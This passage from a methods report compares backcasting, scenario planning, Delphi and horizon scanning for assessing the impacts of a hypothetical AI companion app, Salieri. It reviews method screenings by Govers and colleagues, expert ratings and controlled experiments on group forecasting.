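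### More factors, or one dated path

Bishop and colleagues find it "devilishly hard" to capture the future's uncertainties in two dimensions. In Salieri's matrix, for example, the team dropped regulation because it was tied too closely to dependence, although regulation may matter more than where the software runs.

Morphological analysis allows any number of factors, each with several possible states. A scenario combines one state from each factor, so five factors with three states each give 243 scenarios, too many to discuss. The team therefore checks the states in pairs. Five factors form ten pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of states, so there are 90 judgements to make. Each impossible pair of states rules out 27 scenarios, one for each combination of the other three factors' states. For example, if all companions run on users' own devices, no company can charge by the message,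 so every scenario that combines these two states is removed. Software can remove the impossible scenarios and rank the rest by how well their states fit together.

The two-axis matrix is a special case of morphological analysis, with two factors of two states each. Its advantage is that people can remember four futures and compare them in an afternoon. Morphological analysis usually needs an experienced facilitator, and Hines does not think it is particularly widely used today. It also leaves the team to pick a few scenarios from a long list. Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, name two common faults in the resulting sets. Either all the scenarios stay close to business as usual, or the set arbitrarily mixes cautious scenarios with extreme ones.

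For a small team, a less laborious safeguard is to finish the two-axis exercise and then check whether a third uncertainty would change any cell in the results. Strict regulation might ban the sale of message credits to under-18s, which would change "robust" to "modify" in the Café. No plausible regulation would make a session cap useful in the Shed, so the developers can spend their remaining time on credits.

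Other scenario writers describe a single path with dates. A narrative about Salieri might have a phone maker give away a companion in March 2028. By the end of 2029 most teenagers use one, in 2030 two small companies close, and in 2031 a government bans companions for children. Such a story shows how one event leads to another, which a matrix doesn't show, and anyone can later check the dates against what happened.

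The whole path is much less likely than any one of its steps. Suppose the writers give the phone maker's move a 70% chance, and give each of the three later events a 70% chance if the previous ones have happened. The whole path then has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. It is one branch of what Bishop and colleagues describe as a probability tree, in which the future splits at each event and the probabilities of all the final outcomes add up to 100%. Writers who publish only this branch omit outcomes with a combined probability of about 76%.

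Readers easily miss this, because every detail that makes a story more convincing also makes it less probable. People often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. It also affects the Hotel, where the lonely 20-year-old is easier to picture than a privacy breach in the Café. Advocates of scenarios reply that the stories are meant to get managers to take unfamiliar futures seriously, which a dry summary rarely does. They also offer several stories at once, which makes it harder to believe in just one, but only if all the stories are about equally vivid. Salieri's team can also ask people to judge how likely each bare combination is before reading the narratives, and use only those answers where probabilities matter.

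### When backcasting suits a problem

Backcasting came out of an argument over energy in the 1970s. Forecasters extended past trends, projected rapidly growing demand, and planned large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants to meet it. In 1976 Amory Lovins proposed that planners instead describe one or more desirable futures and work backward to the policies that would lead to them, because he thought future demand depended mainly on present policy. John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, named the method "energy backcasting" in 1982.

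Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, extended backcasting to environment and development problems, with changes over 20 to 100 years. Quist (2007), in *Backcasting for a sustainable future*, sets out Robinson's six steps. Analysts decide on their objectives and turn them into specific goals, constraints and targets. They describe the present system, including its flows of materials, and specify the outside conditions that will affect it. They then construct a scenario that leads to the goals and assess its social, economic and environmental consequences. If the scenario is physically impossible or too harmful, they rework it. Robinson wanted to show how feasible different goals were and what each would imply, not to produce blueprints.

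Working backward can also free people from assumptions about what is possible today. Bishop and colleagues describe how John Anderson of NASA asked engineers to imagine a one-day trip to Jupiter, which would have taken months with the most powerful rockets. He asked them to suppose the mission had happened and identify the technologies it had required. He then repeated the question for each component until they reached research they could start now. The engineers were still unlikely to get to Jupiter in a day, but they had found projects that their usual planning would have missed.

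Quist summarises five conditions under which, according to the Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg in 1996, backcasting is particularly useful: the problem is complex and persistent; it calls for major change; dominant trends are part of the problem; markets don't deal with it satisfactorily because some of the costs fall on outsiders; and the time horizon is long enough to develop a real alternative.

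Emotional dependence on AI companions meets the first four conditions reasonably well. The trend towards longer conversations is part of the problem, and when a user withdraws, friends and parents are harmed in ways that don't appear in any company's accounts. The time horizon fits less well, because five or six years is short for changing an industry, though long enough to change one product. Backcasting therefore suits Salieri's business model better than it suits next month's release, for which a list of known risks is enough.

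Two other Swedish researchers, Höjer and Mattsson, suggest making a forecast first and backcasting only if the goal looks out of reach on present trends. This could save Salieri's team some work, since they would have little need for a plan if experts already expected companion users to gain friends.

### A backward path for Salieri

The desired end state has to be specific enough that someone can tell whether it has been reached. "Salieri is good for its users" is too vague. The team could instead write, "By December 2032, an outside trial has found that lonely people who used Salieri for a year gained more close friends than similar people who did not use it."

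The team then compares this future with late 2026. The app's developers measure how long people talk to it but know nothing about their friendships. The planned message credits would make the heaviest users the most profitable. Nobody outside the company has studied the app. GO-Science suggests using the same six categories as in a horizon scan, so that the team looks beyond technical differences.

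Next the team asks what must have happened just before the end state, and before that. The trial follows each person for a year, and recruitment and analysis take most of another, so it has to begin by January 2031. The trial needs a version of Salieri that stays the same throughout. The developers will not build that version while their income depends on long conversations, so the change in pricing has to come first. GO-Science also has the team mark whether it controls each event wholly, partly or not at all.

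| Deadline | What has to be true | Who acts | Team's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2032 | The trial reports a gain in friendships | University researchers | Partly |
| January 2031 | Recruitment starts, using a fixed version of the app | Researchers and developers | Partly |
| January 2030 | Salieri earns the same from a light user as from a heavy one | Managers and investors | Partly |
| June 2029 | Rivals may no longer sell extra messages | Regulators | None |
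| June 2028 | A pilot identifies which of the companion's habits lead users to contact friends | Designers and volunteers | Wholly |
| Launch, 2027 | The app asks consenting users about their friendships every three months | Developers | Wholly |

The team then tests whether the path is feasible. Suppose message credits would bring in 40% of revenue by 2029. Dropping them within a year could bankrupt the company, so the path fails at the 2030 milestone. The team can postpone the end state, phase out credits over several years, or launch without them in 2027, when no income depends on them yet. The last choice is the easiest to carry out, and the team would have to make it this winter.

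The 2029 milestone is different because the team can't make it happen. For such an event, GO-Science's procedure asks users to identify who controls it, what follows if it doesn't occur, and what could make it more likely. If regulators do nothing, rivals will keep the heaviest users and Salieri will be a smaller business, but the trial can still go ahead. To make the milestone more likely, the team can publish its pilot results and answer the regulator's consultations. It should also test the path against the four futures. In the Shed and the Cabin, people alter their own companions, so a trial of one fixed version would show little about how most people live with them.

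It helps to ask who would have to change and what stands in the way. *Backcasting* (2026), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, sorts these obstacles into each group's values, premises and resources. The pilot could correct the premise of investors who believe that more conversation always means more profit, but more evidence won't move investors who understand the trade-off and prefer the profit, because their values are different.

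The procedure is less fixed than the table suggests. *Transition Scenarios via Backcasting* notes that the literature gives few specifics on how to construct the path, and quotes Dreborg's view that backcasting is more "a general approach" than a method. Two competent teams could start from the same end state and produce different milestones. GO-Science's 90-minute version makes use of such differences. One group builds a timeline forward from the present while another works backward from the goal. They work for half an hour without seeing each other's timelines, then compare them. Milestones that appear on only one timeline are worth discussing.

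The results can also go unused. Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006), in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation*, argue that backcasting often has only a weak link to present policy-making. They propose ending the exercise with value-focused thinking, in which decision-makers set out what they care about and use it to develop and compare options. For Salieri, the comparison might be between launching with and without credits, judged on revenue, friendships and how hard it would be to change course later.

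### Whose preferred future

Salieri's end state assumes that having more human friends is better. A housebound man of 80 who enjoys his evenings with the app may disagree, and he might reasonably resent a companion that keeps telling him to call someone. Quist points out that Robinson's method does not specify who sets the goals or how. Whoever chooses the end state therefore settles much of the outcome before the analysis begins, and careful work on the milestones can make that choice look like a technical result.

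One reply is to let more people choose the desired future. Since the early 1990s, Dutch researchers have run participatory backcasting, in which companies, public bodies and interest groups help develop the vision of the future and the plan for reaching it. Robinson later worked on a version for the Georgia Basin in western Canada, in which residents adjusted the inputs to a computer model, saw the resulting future and tried again until it was closer to what they wanted.

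Participants don't always help set the goal. In the Dutch government's Sustainable Technology Development programme, officials at the participating ministries and some leading companies approved the main assumptions before the individual studies began, including a 40-year horizon and a twentyfold improvement in environmental efficiency. People who joined later could discuss how to meet the target but had not helped set it.

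A more modest reply is to backcast from several end states and compare their trade-offs. Salieri's team could add a path to "users who want only a companion can keep one safely for life". That path would need a fund, absent from the friendship path, to keep the service running after a bankruptcy. The team would still have to choose between the two paths, but it could see what it would be giving up.

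Analysts can also work backward from a future they want to avoid, as Robinson noted. This is closer to ordinary impact assessment, and people with different goals may agree more easily on what would be a disaster. If the team starts from the Hotel scenario and asks what must have happened just before, it will soon identify pricing that rewards long conversations and the lack of any exit for users when a company fails. A developer can change both before launch.

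### Chaining the four methods

The methods fit together because each needs something that another produces. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) has participants backcast from desired futures they have already developed with other tools. GO-Science's most thorough sequence includes all four methods, along with interviews, driver mapping, stress-testing and a roadmap. It places Delphi before or alongside the scan so that experts' opinions guide it. A team with no clear idea of what to ask the experts would do better to scan first.

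For Salieri, the scan might produce six issues with evidence for each, including a note that free companion models now run on ordinary phones. The developers turn the issues into Delphi questions, asking the panel separately how much each issue matters and how it will turn out. An issue that the panel agrees is important belongs in all four futures if the panel also agrees on the outcome, and is a candidate for an axis if the panel remains split. Forcing the panel into consensus would remove the disagreement that the scenario team needs to choose its axes.

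The scenario team's narratives help people say which future they want and which they want to avoid, and its four futures provide conditions under which the backcasting team can test its path. The backcasting team then tells the scanners what to look for. Salieri's path depends on regulators acting by 2029, so somebody should run an issue-centred scan for draft rules, court cases and complaints about message credits.

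Mistakes in one stage also carry over into the next. If no scanner had noticed the free models, the panel would not have rated them, the matrix would have had no Shed or Cabin, and the session cap would have looked like a sound plan. An open question in the first Delphi round lets the panel add what the scan missed. The scenario team can also check for omissions by inviting one or two people who took no part in the earlier stages and asking them, before they see the axes, what could ruin the product.

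## Reviews that screen the methods against criteria

A small team rarely has time to run all four methods, so it has to choose. To help, researchers have checked descriptions of the methods against a list of criteria without trying any of them out. This desk screening takes little effort and covers many methods at once. The screening closest to AI impact assessment is the one Govers and colleagues did before their workshops on Salieri.

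### From 30 methods to two

Govers and colleagues wanted structured methods because, in ordinary brainstorming, people have to wait for others to finish speaking, and they hold back ideas for fear of being judged. The researchers report finding 30 candidate methods in three sources: the United Nations Futures Lab, the UK government's foresight material, and a 2009 collection of 39 peer-reviewed chapters from the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers.

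The researchers kept a method only if it met four criteria. Three of these, introduced earlier, are future orientation (which they call considering "future implications"), breadth and fit to a single product. The fourth is that the method focuses on divergent or convergent thinking.

Backcasting, Delphi and the Futures Wheel passed the screening, as did visioning, SWOT analysis and Empathy Mapping. In visioning, a group describes a future it wants. A SWOT analysis lists strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. In Empathy Mapping, a team picks one kind of user and fills in what that person sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels.

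Scenario planning failed the criterion on future implications, and horizon scanning failed the one on divergent or convergent thinking. The researchers' table lists 19 rejected methods. Ten failed on breadth, five on the kind of thinking, three on future implications, and one because it doesn't apply to products.

Govers and colleagues chose two of the six remaining methods, the Futures Wheel for divergent thinking about society and Empathy Mapping for convergent thinking about users. They chose these because commercial risk-assessment platforms and earlier research already used them. One platform, 4strat's Foresight Strategy Cockpit, has both, and its users include the European Commission. This reason makes sense for a study of how AI can help with brainstorming, because the results then apply to tools people already have, but it doesn't show that backcasting or Delphi would have done worse.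 The researchers list this choice as a limitation and suggest that others test more methods.

### Verdicts that are hard to defend

The strangest verdict is on scenario planning. Govers and colleagues reject it for not being designed to consider future implications, but the same table gives its aim as "implication analysis". The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) toolkit they drew on doesn't support the rejection either, since it groups scenarios with SWOT, visioning and Futures Wheels, and the other three all passed. GO-Science's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight* (2025) gives scenarios as one of two examples of foresight methods, with the explanation "describing what the future might be like". Empathy Mapping passed on future implications, although its six prompts are all in the present tense.

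External scenarios describe the world around a product, so they don't directly list its effects on people. This could be a reason to exclude them, though Govers and colleagues don't make this argument. Salieri's developers wrote four futures and learned most about their own options only when they tested those options. A team that needs a list of impacts quickly might reasonably skip external scenarios. But the same argument would exclude backcasting, which produces a list of milestones and whose aim in the table is "deriving actions". It is also only partly true, since writing the Hotel scenario showed that users could lose their companions overnight if a company fails.

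Whether horizon scanning passes the screening depends on a criterion that the researchers worded in two ways. In the main text, a method must "focus on divergent or convergent thinking". The appendix lists "employing both divergent and convergent thinking equally" under "exclusion criteria".

If the appendix wording is a requirement, like the other three items on the list, the two methods the researchers chose should have failed, because they describe the Futures Wheel as divergent and Empathy Mapping as convergent. Reading it as a ground for rejection fits the main text and could explain why horizon scanning failed, since scanners collect widely and then score and shortlist. But Delphi should then have failed too, since GO-Science's version also moves from suggesting ideas to narrowing them down.

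Perhaps the researchers meant to exclude methods that mainly gather or process information. Trend analysis and consensus forecasting failed on the same criterion, and neither has much in common with brainstorming. Rafael Popper's 2008 classification of foresight methods, the "foresight diamond", similarly places scanning close to evidence and Delphi close to expertise. If so, the verdict is a good reason not to attempt a horizon scan in a short workshop, but it doesn't show that a scan has little to offer an impact assessment. Salieri's team learned from its scan that free companion models now run on ordinary phones, and half of its scenarios followed from that.

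The distinction mattered little once the workshops began, because Govers and colleagues put every method through the same three stages of brainstorming. In this way the organisers supplied whichever kind of thinking a method lacked, and they could have done the same for a scan's results.

The table's row numbers run up to 30, but it has only 25 rows because 8, 10, 14, 19 and 27 are missing. The gaps probably don't affect the 12 tools in GO-Science's toolkit or the four methods compared here, since all of them are present. The sources are more varied than the main text suggests, and the table credits Wikipedia for one method. Only ten rows cite the 39-chapter collection, and the researchers don't explain how they picked from it.

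Other oddities suggest that the verdicts depend on who was judging. Policy stress-testing failed on breadth and wind-tunnel testing failed on the kind of thinking involved, although these are usually two names for the same step. "Foresight" is listed as a separate method and failed for being too narrow. The table also gives only one reason for each rejection, so readers can't tell whether horizon scanning and scenario planning met the other three criteria. Govers and colleagues had five annotators rate each impact from their workshops and measured how far the annotators agreed, but they report no such check on the methods. A second person who applied the same criteria independently might well have produced a different list.

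The largest omission is practicality, as none of the four criteria concerns time, money or skill. Delphi passed, although it can take months and the researchers' early workshops lasted 1 hour 45 minutes. Such information exists for some methods. For driver mapping, the United Nations Development Programme's *Foresight Playbook Appendix* (2022) specifies groups of 5 to 10 people, two to three hours, a facilitator, and a mix of experts and stakeholders. If the screening table had a line like this for every method, a team could first rule out those it lacks the time, money or skill to use.

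### Expert ratings from 2020

Asking a panel to rate the methods avoids relying on one research team's judgement. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) did this in *Forecasting AI Progress*, a Delphi study on how to predict the speed of AI development. They invited 32 people, most of whom had worked on economics, technology forecasting or AI forecasting. Fifteen answered the first questionnaire and suggested research questions and methods. Twelve of them then rated each item on the combined list from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility. They could skip items, so the number of raters varies by item.

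The panel rated both Delphi and scenario analysis close to average for importance and above average for feasibility. For importance, Delphi averaged 3.69 from seven raters and scenario analysis 3.59 from nine, compared with 3.64 across all 29 methods. For feasibility, Delphi averaged 4.29 from seven raters and scenario analysis 4.08 from eight, compared with 3.88 overall.

The scores for Delphi and scenario analysis are too close to support a ranking. If one of the seven raters had given Delphi one point less for importance, its average would have fallen to 3.55, below that of scenario analysis. The raters also had little chance to learn from one another, because they rated each item only once and the optional discussion beforehand drew two minor comments. They were also judging the feasibility of Delphi while taking part in one, and the 17 people who never answered the invitation might have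 given it a lower score.

The panel was also rating methods for forecasting AI progress, such as when a system will reach a certain score on a test, whereas an impact assessment is about what a system does to people. Extrapolation, which extends past trends, did better than either method, with 4.07 for importance and 4.40 for feasibility. It works well for the playing strength of chess programs, but Salieri's developers have no trend line for their users' friendships. Horizon scanning and backcasting received no ratings, apparently because nobody on the panel had suggested them for the list, at least under those names. Only one of the two invited specialists in AI foresight took part.

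The ratings of research questions are more informative. The panel gave an importance rating of 4.14 to the question of how well existing methods, such as prediction markets and Delphi, forecast technology. So although the panelists rated Delphi above average, they still saw its effectiveness as an open question. They also rated the question "What are the most probable AI development scenarios?" as important (4.11) but hard to answer (2.86). They evidently thought it much easier to carry out a scenario analysis than to work out which scenario is most likely.

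These scores are best read as history, because the panel gave them two years before ChatGPT appeared and expert opinion about AI has changed a great deal since. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes two large surveys of experts held a year apart. Between the two, the median forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The report also finds that the field still lacks forecasts whose outcomes are known, so nobody can yet rank the methods by their record on advanced AI.

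Their advice gives scenario planning a larger role than its 3.59 would suggest. They recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios, because knowing that an event has a 20% chance does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a particular action would change that chance. Salieri's team would face the same problem with a forecast of how common dependence will become. To be useful, the forecast would have to be conditional, with one estimate if the app sells message credits and another if it doesn't.

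### Sorting by purpose and by cost

*A Practical Guide to Using Futures Methods in Health Care* (Mesko, 2025) matches methods to purposes without ranking them. The matches are much the same as in GO-Science's toolkit, but the guide places more emphasis on combining methods, since one method rarely gives a complete picture.

The supporting evidence is a set of published health care studies. In one, researchers started from a world whose health systems could withstand a pandemic in 2030 and worked backward to 13 strategic plans. In another, biomedical engineers used horizon scanning to look for remote monitoring tools and recommended actions to the UK's health department. These cases show that people in health care can complete such exercises, but not how often the exercises fail, because teams seldom publish articles about the ones they abandon.

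Mesko also points out that there is no standard for deciding which method to use when, and presumes that most practitioners go by personal preference. If so, a review of which methods people have used will partly reflect those preferences. Govers and colleagues said they made their final choice because commercial platforms already included those two methods, and that inclusion would also partly reflect preference.

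The guide recommends backcasting and basic scenario analysis for places with few resources because they need little more than pen and paper. But a team's main expense is the time of people who know the subject, rather than materials. Salieri's backward path, for example, depended on someone knowing how long a trial takes.

Diefenbach, Stoll and Ullrich (2025), in *Critical Foresight of Human-Computer Interaction*, rated resources more systematically. They narrowed about 150 sources to 40 methods for anticipating the ethical or social harms of new technology, and classified each method by time horizon, intended users and the resources it needs. They rated Delphi's needs "high", because it takes experts, a facilitator, questionnaires, software and time, and the Futures Wheel's "low", listing only pen, paper and creativity.

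They count the Futures Wheel as one of seven scenario planning methods and rate the other six "medium". That classification is another reason to doubt the Govers screening, which passed the Futures Wheel on future implications but failed scenario planning. The seven don't include the standard matrix with two uncertainties, so "medium" is only a rough guide to what that matrix would take. Horizon scanning and backcasting have no row, possibly because the review included only methods that focus on the ethical or social consequences of technology.

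"High" is also a broad category, covering both Delphi and staging a future in virtual reality, which need quite different resources. Emailing questionnaires to a dozen experts costs a small company little money, but it could easily take longer than the company has before launch. This helps explain why the 2020 panel rated Delphi as highly feasible. Its members were mostly researchers and forecasters, who often know suitable experts and can wait months for an answer. Diefenbach and colleagues list policymakers and academics as the intended users of Delphi, but not designers or developers.

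They argue that people won't use a method that demands too much, and that a light assessment may be better than none. They have a stake in this conclusion because they propose their own light method, Cassandra, but it agrees with the earlier finding that developer teams have trouble getting an assessment started. They suggest borrowing part of Delphi by having stakeholders anonymously rate a team's list of possible effects, in repeated rounds, for plausibility, likelihood and severity. Salieri's developers could do this within a week or two by asking ten colleagues and outsiders to rate their list, read one another's reasons and rate it again.

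### The verdicts side by side

The table below lists the verdicts. "Not stated" means Govers and colleagues rejected the method on another criterion and gave no result for this one.

| Criterion | Horizon scanning | Delphi | Scenario planning | Backcasting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers future implications | Not stated | Pass | Fail | Pass | Govers and colleagues |
| Suits broad contexts | Not stated | Pass | Not stated | Pass | Govers and colleagues |
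| Applies to a product | Not stated | Pass | Not stated | Pass | Govers and colleagues |
| Focuses on divergent or convergent thinking | Fail | Pass | Not stated | Pass | Govers and colleagues |
| Importance for forecasting AI progress (1 to 5) | Not rated | 3.69 | 3.59 | Not rated | Gruetzemacher and colleagues |
| Feasibility for forecasting AI progress (1 to 5) | Not rated | 4.29 | 4.08 | Not rated | Gruetzemacher and colleagues |
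| Resources needed | Not rated | High | Medium for six related methods | Not rated | Diefenbach and colleagues |
| Needs little more than pen and paper | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, in its basic form | Yes | Mesko |

The table has only one verdict on horizon scanning, and it rests on the criterion with two wordings. A team that dropped scanning because of this table would be acting on a gap in the research. Backcasting looks best, with five favourable entries and none against it, but four come from one screening and the fifth is about stationery. No row covers accuracy or effect on decisions because none of these reviewers judged the four methods on either.

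Even a careful screening would have to treat each method as fixed, although organisers run the same method in very different ways. GO-Science's 90-minute backcasting exercise is far lighter than Robinson's six-step analysis, and a real-time Delphi can be much quicker than a classical one. A rating such as "high" or "pass" applies to the version the reviewer had in mind, which reviewers seldom specify. Results can also differ between groups following the same procedure. Mesko notes that they depend heavily on the participants' skills, which no description of a method includes.

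A reviewer also cannot tell from a description whether a method helps people notice anything new. A team that used a Futures Wheel might have found the same consequences just as easily by talking for an hour over a blank sheet of paper. To find out, researchers have to give similar teams the same product, ask them to use different methods, and compare the consequences they list.

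## Controlled experiments

Researchers have run controlled experiments on Delphi since about 1970 and on scenario planning since the 1990s, almost always on subjects other than AI. They usually measured how close a group came to a known number, or how far an exercise changed people's judgements, neither of which directly measures the quality of a list of impacts. In 2025 Govers and colleagues compared lists of AI impacts, but they used the Futures Wheel and Empathy Mapping, not any of the four methods in this report.

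### Delphi against averages and meetings

A Delphi study takes months of work, so it is worth doing only if it does better than easier ways of using the same experts. The easiest is to ask each person separately and average the answers, which researchers call a statistical group. Another is to hold an ordinary meeting. Rowe and Wright's *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001) summarises the studies they had collected for an earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi did better than statistical groups in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. It did better than ordinary meetings in five studies and worse in one, with two ties.

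Some of the 12 results in Delphi's favor are weak. Five studies found a statistically significant gain in accuracy over the rounds, but two of them may report the same data. In another five, Delphi was ahead more often than not, or by a margin too small to rule out chance. The last two found a benefit only under some conditions. In one, panels got better at predicting when an event would happen but not whether it would. In the other, run by Jolson and Rossow in 1971, computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own field and less accurate on others.

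Expertise matters because of how people respond to feedback. Someone who has no idea of the diameter of Jupiter, a typical question in these experiments, will sensibly move towards the group's average, but that average comes from other people who don't know either. Most of the experiments used students, so Rowe and Wright suspect that the laboratory results understate how well Delphi works with real experts. A 1975 experiment by Brockhoff is less encouraging for impact assessment. His Delphi groups seemed to beat meetings on almanac questions, about facts anyone can look up, but did worse on forecasts. Rowe and Wright caution that the forecasts may have been harder.

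Other experimenters tried to find out which part of the procedure helps. In two studies, control groups that answered the questions again without feedback did as well as the Delphi groups or better. However, experimenters tend to feed back only a mean or median, which gives people a reason to conform but no arguments to consider. In 1996 Rowe and Wright compared giving people no feedback, averages alone, or the panel's reasons alone before they answered again. Accuracy improved most among people who saw reasons. They changed their forecasts less often than the others, but their changes tended to be towards the right answer. Salieri's team should therefore send its panel the gambling researcher's comment about heavy users, even if it has to leave out the histogram.

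Panel size seems to have little effect on the accuracy of Delphi. Brockhoff found no clear difference between panels of 5, 7, 9 and 11 people, and another experiment found none between groups of 3, 7 and 11. Accuracy peaked at the third round in one study and the fourth in another. A small company that can recruit only seven suitable people for three rounds can therefore still consider Delphi.

### An experiment with four group methods

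Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, ran the most direct comparison. They randomly assigned 227 University of Pennsylvania students to 44 groups, 11 for each method. Most groups had four to six members, and each group had an hour to estimate ten percentages. For one question, groups had to estimate the share of the US population aged 65 and over in 2000, given that it was 4.1% in 1900.

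In the meetings, people talked until they had a group answer. The nominal groups wrote private estimates, discussed them, and then wrote private final estimates. The Delphi groups typed estimates and comments into a computer, saw everyone's anonymous answers and comments, and answered once more. In the prediction markets, people bought and sold contracts whose value depended on the right answer, and the final price served as the group's estimate. The researchers paid bonuses for accuracy.

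| Method | Average error (percentage points) | Questions with a significant difference from meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | Better on 2, worse on 0 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 | Better on 1, worse on 1 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 | Better on 0, worse on 3 |
| Meetings | 7.21 | |

Delphi's error was about a fifth smaller than that of the meetings, but across all ten questions the differences between the four methods were not statistically significant. Delphi was the only method that significantly beat a plain average of its members' prior estimates, and the gain was modest. An organisation without time for a Delphi study can get a good part of Delphi's accuracy by averaging independent estimates.

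The set-up favoured meetings, because the students were strangers of equal rank and nobody had much knowledge that the others lacked. In a meeting about Salieri, the person who designed the message credits may be the boss of the person who doubts them, and the school counsellor knows things that nobody else in the room does. Graefe and Armstrong expect meetings to do worse when rank and knowledge differ like this, though they didn't test it.

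The students also rated the process, giving nominal groups the best ratings on almost every question and markets the worst on most. Delphi participants reported the most disagreement but also the most confidence in the answers. That is a good combination for a risk estimate, because a product team that hears no disagreement may conclude there is none. Graefe's thesis, *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, adds a field experiment on long-term forecasts, in which markets did as well as Delphi.

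Direct comparisons of Delphi with nominal groups are inconclusive. Of the studies Rowe and Wright reviewed, two favoured nominal groups, three found no notable difference and one favoured Delphi. Rowe and Wright prefer Delphi mainly because nobody has to travel. For a company whose panel works in one city, a nominal group is quicker and probably about as accurate. Panellists can estimate privately, discuss and estimate privately again in one afternoon.

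### How scenarios change people's judgements

Scenarios contain no estimates that can be marked right or wrong, so experimenters study how scenario planning affects the people who use it. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments on this, all with students.

Two of the three experiments tested confidence, because advocates hope that considering several futures will make planners less sure of any one, and their results were opposite. In Schoemaker's 1993 study, MBA students became less certain after using scenarios, giving wider ranges around their forecasts of, for example, market share. In Kuhn and Sniezek's 1996 study, psychology undergraduates forecast social trends five decades ahead, including Chicago's murder rate, and those who had read scenarios were more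 confident than a control group. Schoemaker's study had no control group, and its students knew their topics better because they had chosen them.

The third experiment dealt with framing bias, the tendency to decide differently when the same fact is worded differently. Salieri's managers might approve a launch after reading that "90% of users will stay independent" but hesitate after reading that "10% will become dependent". Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced this bias, and that it improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. The finding on bias is stronger because the students rated the quality of their own decisions, and people may well think better of their decisions after an engaging exercise.

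Phadnis and colleagues tested scenarios on experts in three workshops for American transport agencies that were choosing investments in roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The agencies invited executives, planners and community representatives. Before seeing any scenario, the experts judged every investment and said how confident they were. Each then read one scenario, spent the morning discussing it with others assigned the same one, and answered the same questions again. In the afternoon the groups presented their scenarios to one another, and everyone answered a third time.

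Average confidence hardly changed. At the second workshop, held at a port, it was 0.811 before the scenarios and 0.814 after them, on a scale where 1 means certain. But 198 of the 285 judgements there changed in some way. At the first workshop, 189 of 343 judgements changed, and the number in favour of investing fell from 274 to 249.

Experts who worked with a single scenario tended to shift their judgements towards it. When they changed their judgement of an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, they became more favourable 63% of the time. For investments the group had found wasteful, they became less favourable 69% of the time. A Salieri team that wrote only the Hotel, the future full of isolated users, would probably end up convinced that the session cap was essential. Experts changed only about 36% of the judgements they had started out certain of, compared with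 roughly 70% of the rest at the first workshop.

The third workshop produced the result most useful to a product team. The researchers asked 27 experts how to fund 13 types of infrastructure, with options ranging from committing to specific projects (the least flexible) to setting money aside for later decisions. The share of answers favouring specific projects fell from 65% before the scenarios to 50% afterwards, while support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. This fits Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, and it suggests that working through several futures can move people towards such decisions without anyone telling them to make them.

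None of the workshops had a control group, because the agencies wanted every expert's full contribution. Some people change their answers when they fill in a questionnaire a second time, so nobody can tell how many of the 198 changes came from the scenarios. The finding that experts followed their scenario is also partly circular, because the researchers compared the experts' judgements with a vote the same experts had cast earlier on which investments were useful. The 351 answers on funding came from 27 people who gave 13 each, so there are fewer independent observations than the significance test assumes.

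A business game offers a cleaner test of whether a change in judgement changes behaviour. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, players had to abandon a strategy that had stopped working, and those who analysed several scenarios were better at switching. The size of this effect depended on the players' earlier performance. The researchers attribute the effect to belief in the new strategy, which the scenarios helped to build.

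### Backcasting and horizon scanning

Experiments on backcasting and horizon scanning seem to be much rarer. No controlled test of backcasting on AI impacts appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. The familiar evidence for the method comes from cases such as the one in which NASA engineers planned a one-day trip to Jupiter, with no comparison group that planned in the usual way.

Some of the evidence on groups also applies to horizon scanning, because participants in the annual conservation scans score items privately before and after discussion, as in the nominal group procedure. The experiments therefore give some reason to trust the scoring as much as a Delphi round. They don't test the search that comes before it, where a scan is most likely to fail. Researchers could test the search by giving several teams the news, patents and forum posts from a past year, having each team search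 them in a different way, and counting how many of the developments that later became important each team found. The teams would have to work on an unfamiliar subject so that they didn't remember the answers.

### Ten workshops on AI impacts

Govers and colleagues studied whether an AI assistant helps a team to brainstorm impacts. After five sessions to design the assistant, they ran ten workshops with 54 people in June and July 2025. Six teams assessed Salieri, and four assessed ArcLight, an invented medical system that monitors kidney patients and helps to allocate transplants. The participants were researchers, students and private-sector workers. Most had some AI experience, and they did not come as existing teams. Backcasting and Delphi had passed the researchers' screening, but the workshops included neither.

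The Futures Wheel teams for Salieri wrote "Chatbot companions will become mainstream" in the centre and worked outwards through three rings, asking what would follow from each item. An answer went into the first ring only if everyone agreed it was plausible. The first ring might hold "people talk to a companion at night instead of phoning a friend", the second "friends stop expecting the call", and the third "more people have nobody to name as an emergency contact". The team waits until the wheel is complete to colour each item as good, bad or neutral and look for mitigations that a company, officials or users could carry out.

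Each Empathy Mapping team filled in its template for two kinds of user, one easy to identify with and one difficult. A Salieri team of people in their twenties might choose a student and then the housebound man of 80. Only the Salieri workshops included free-form teams, the control condition. These teams got a blank canvas and spent the first half listing ideas and the second half grouping them.

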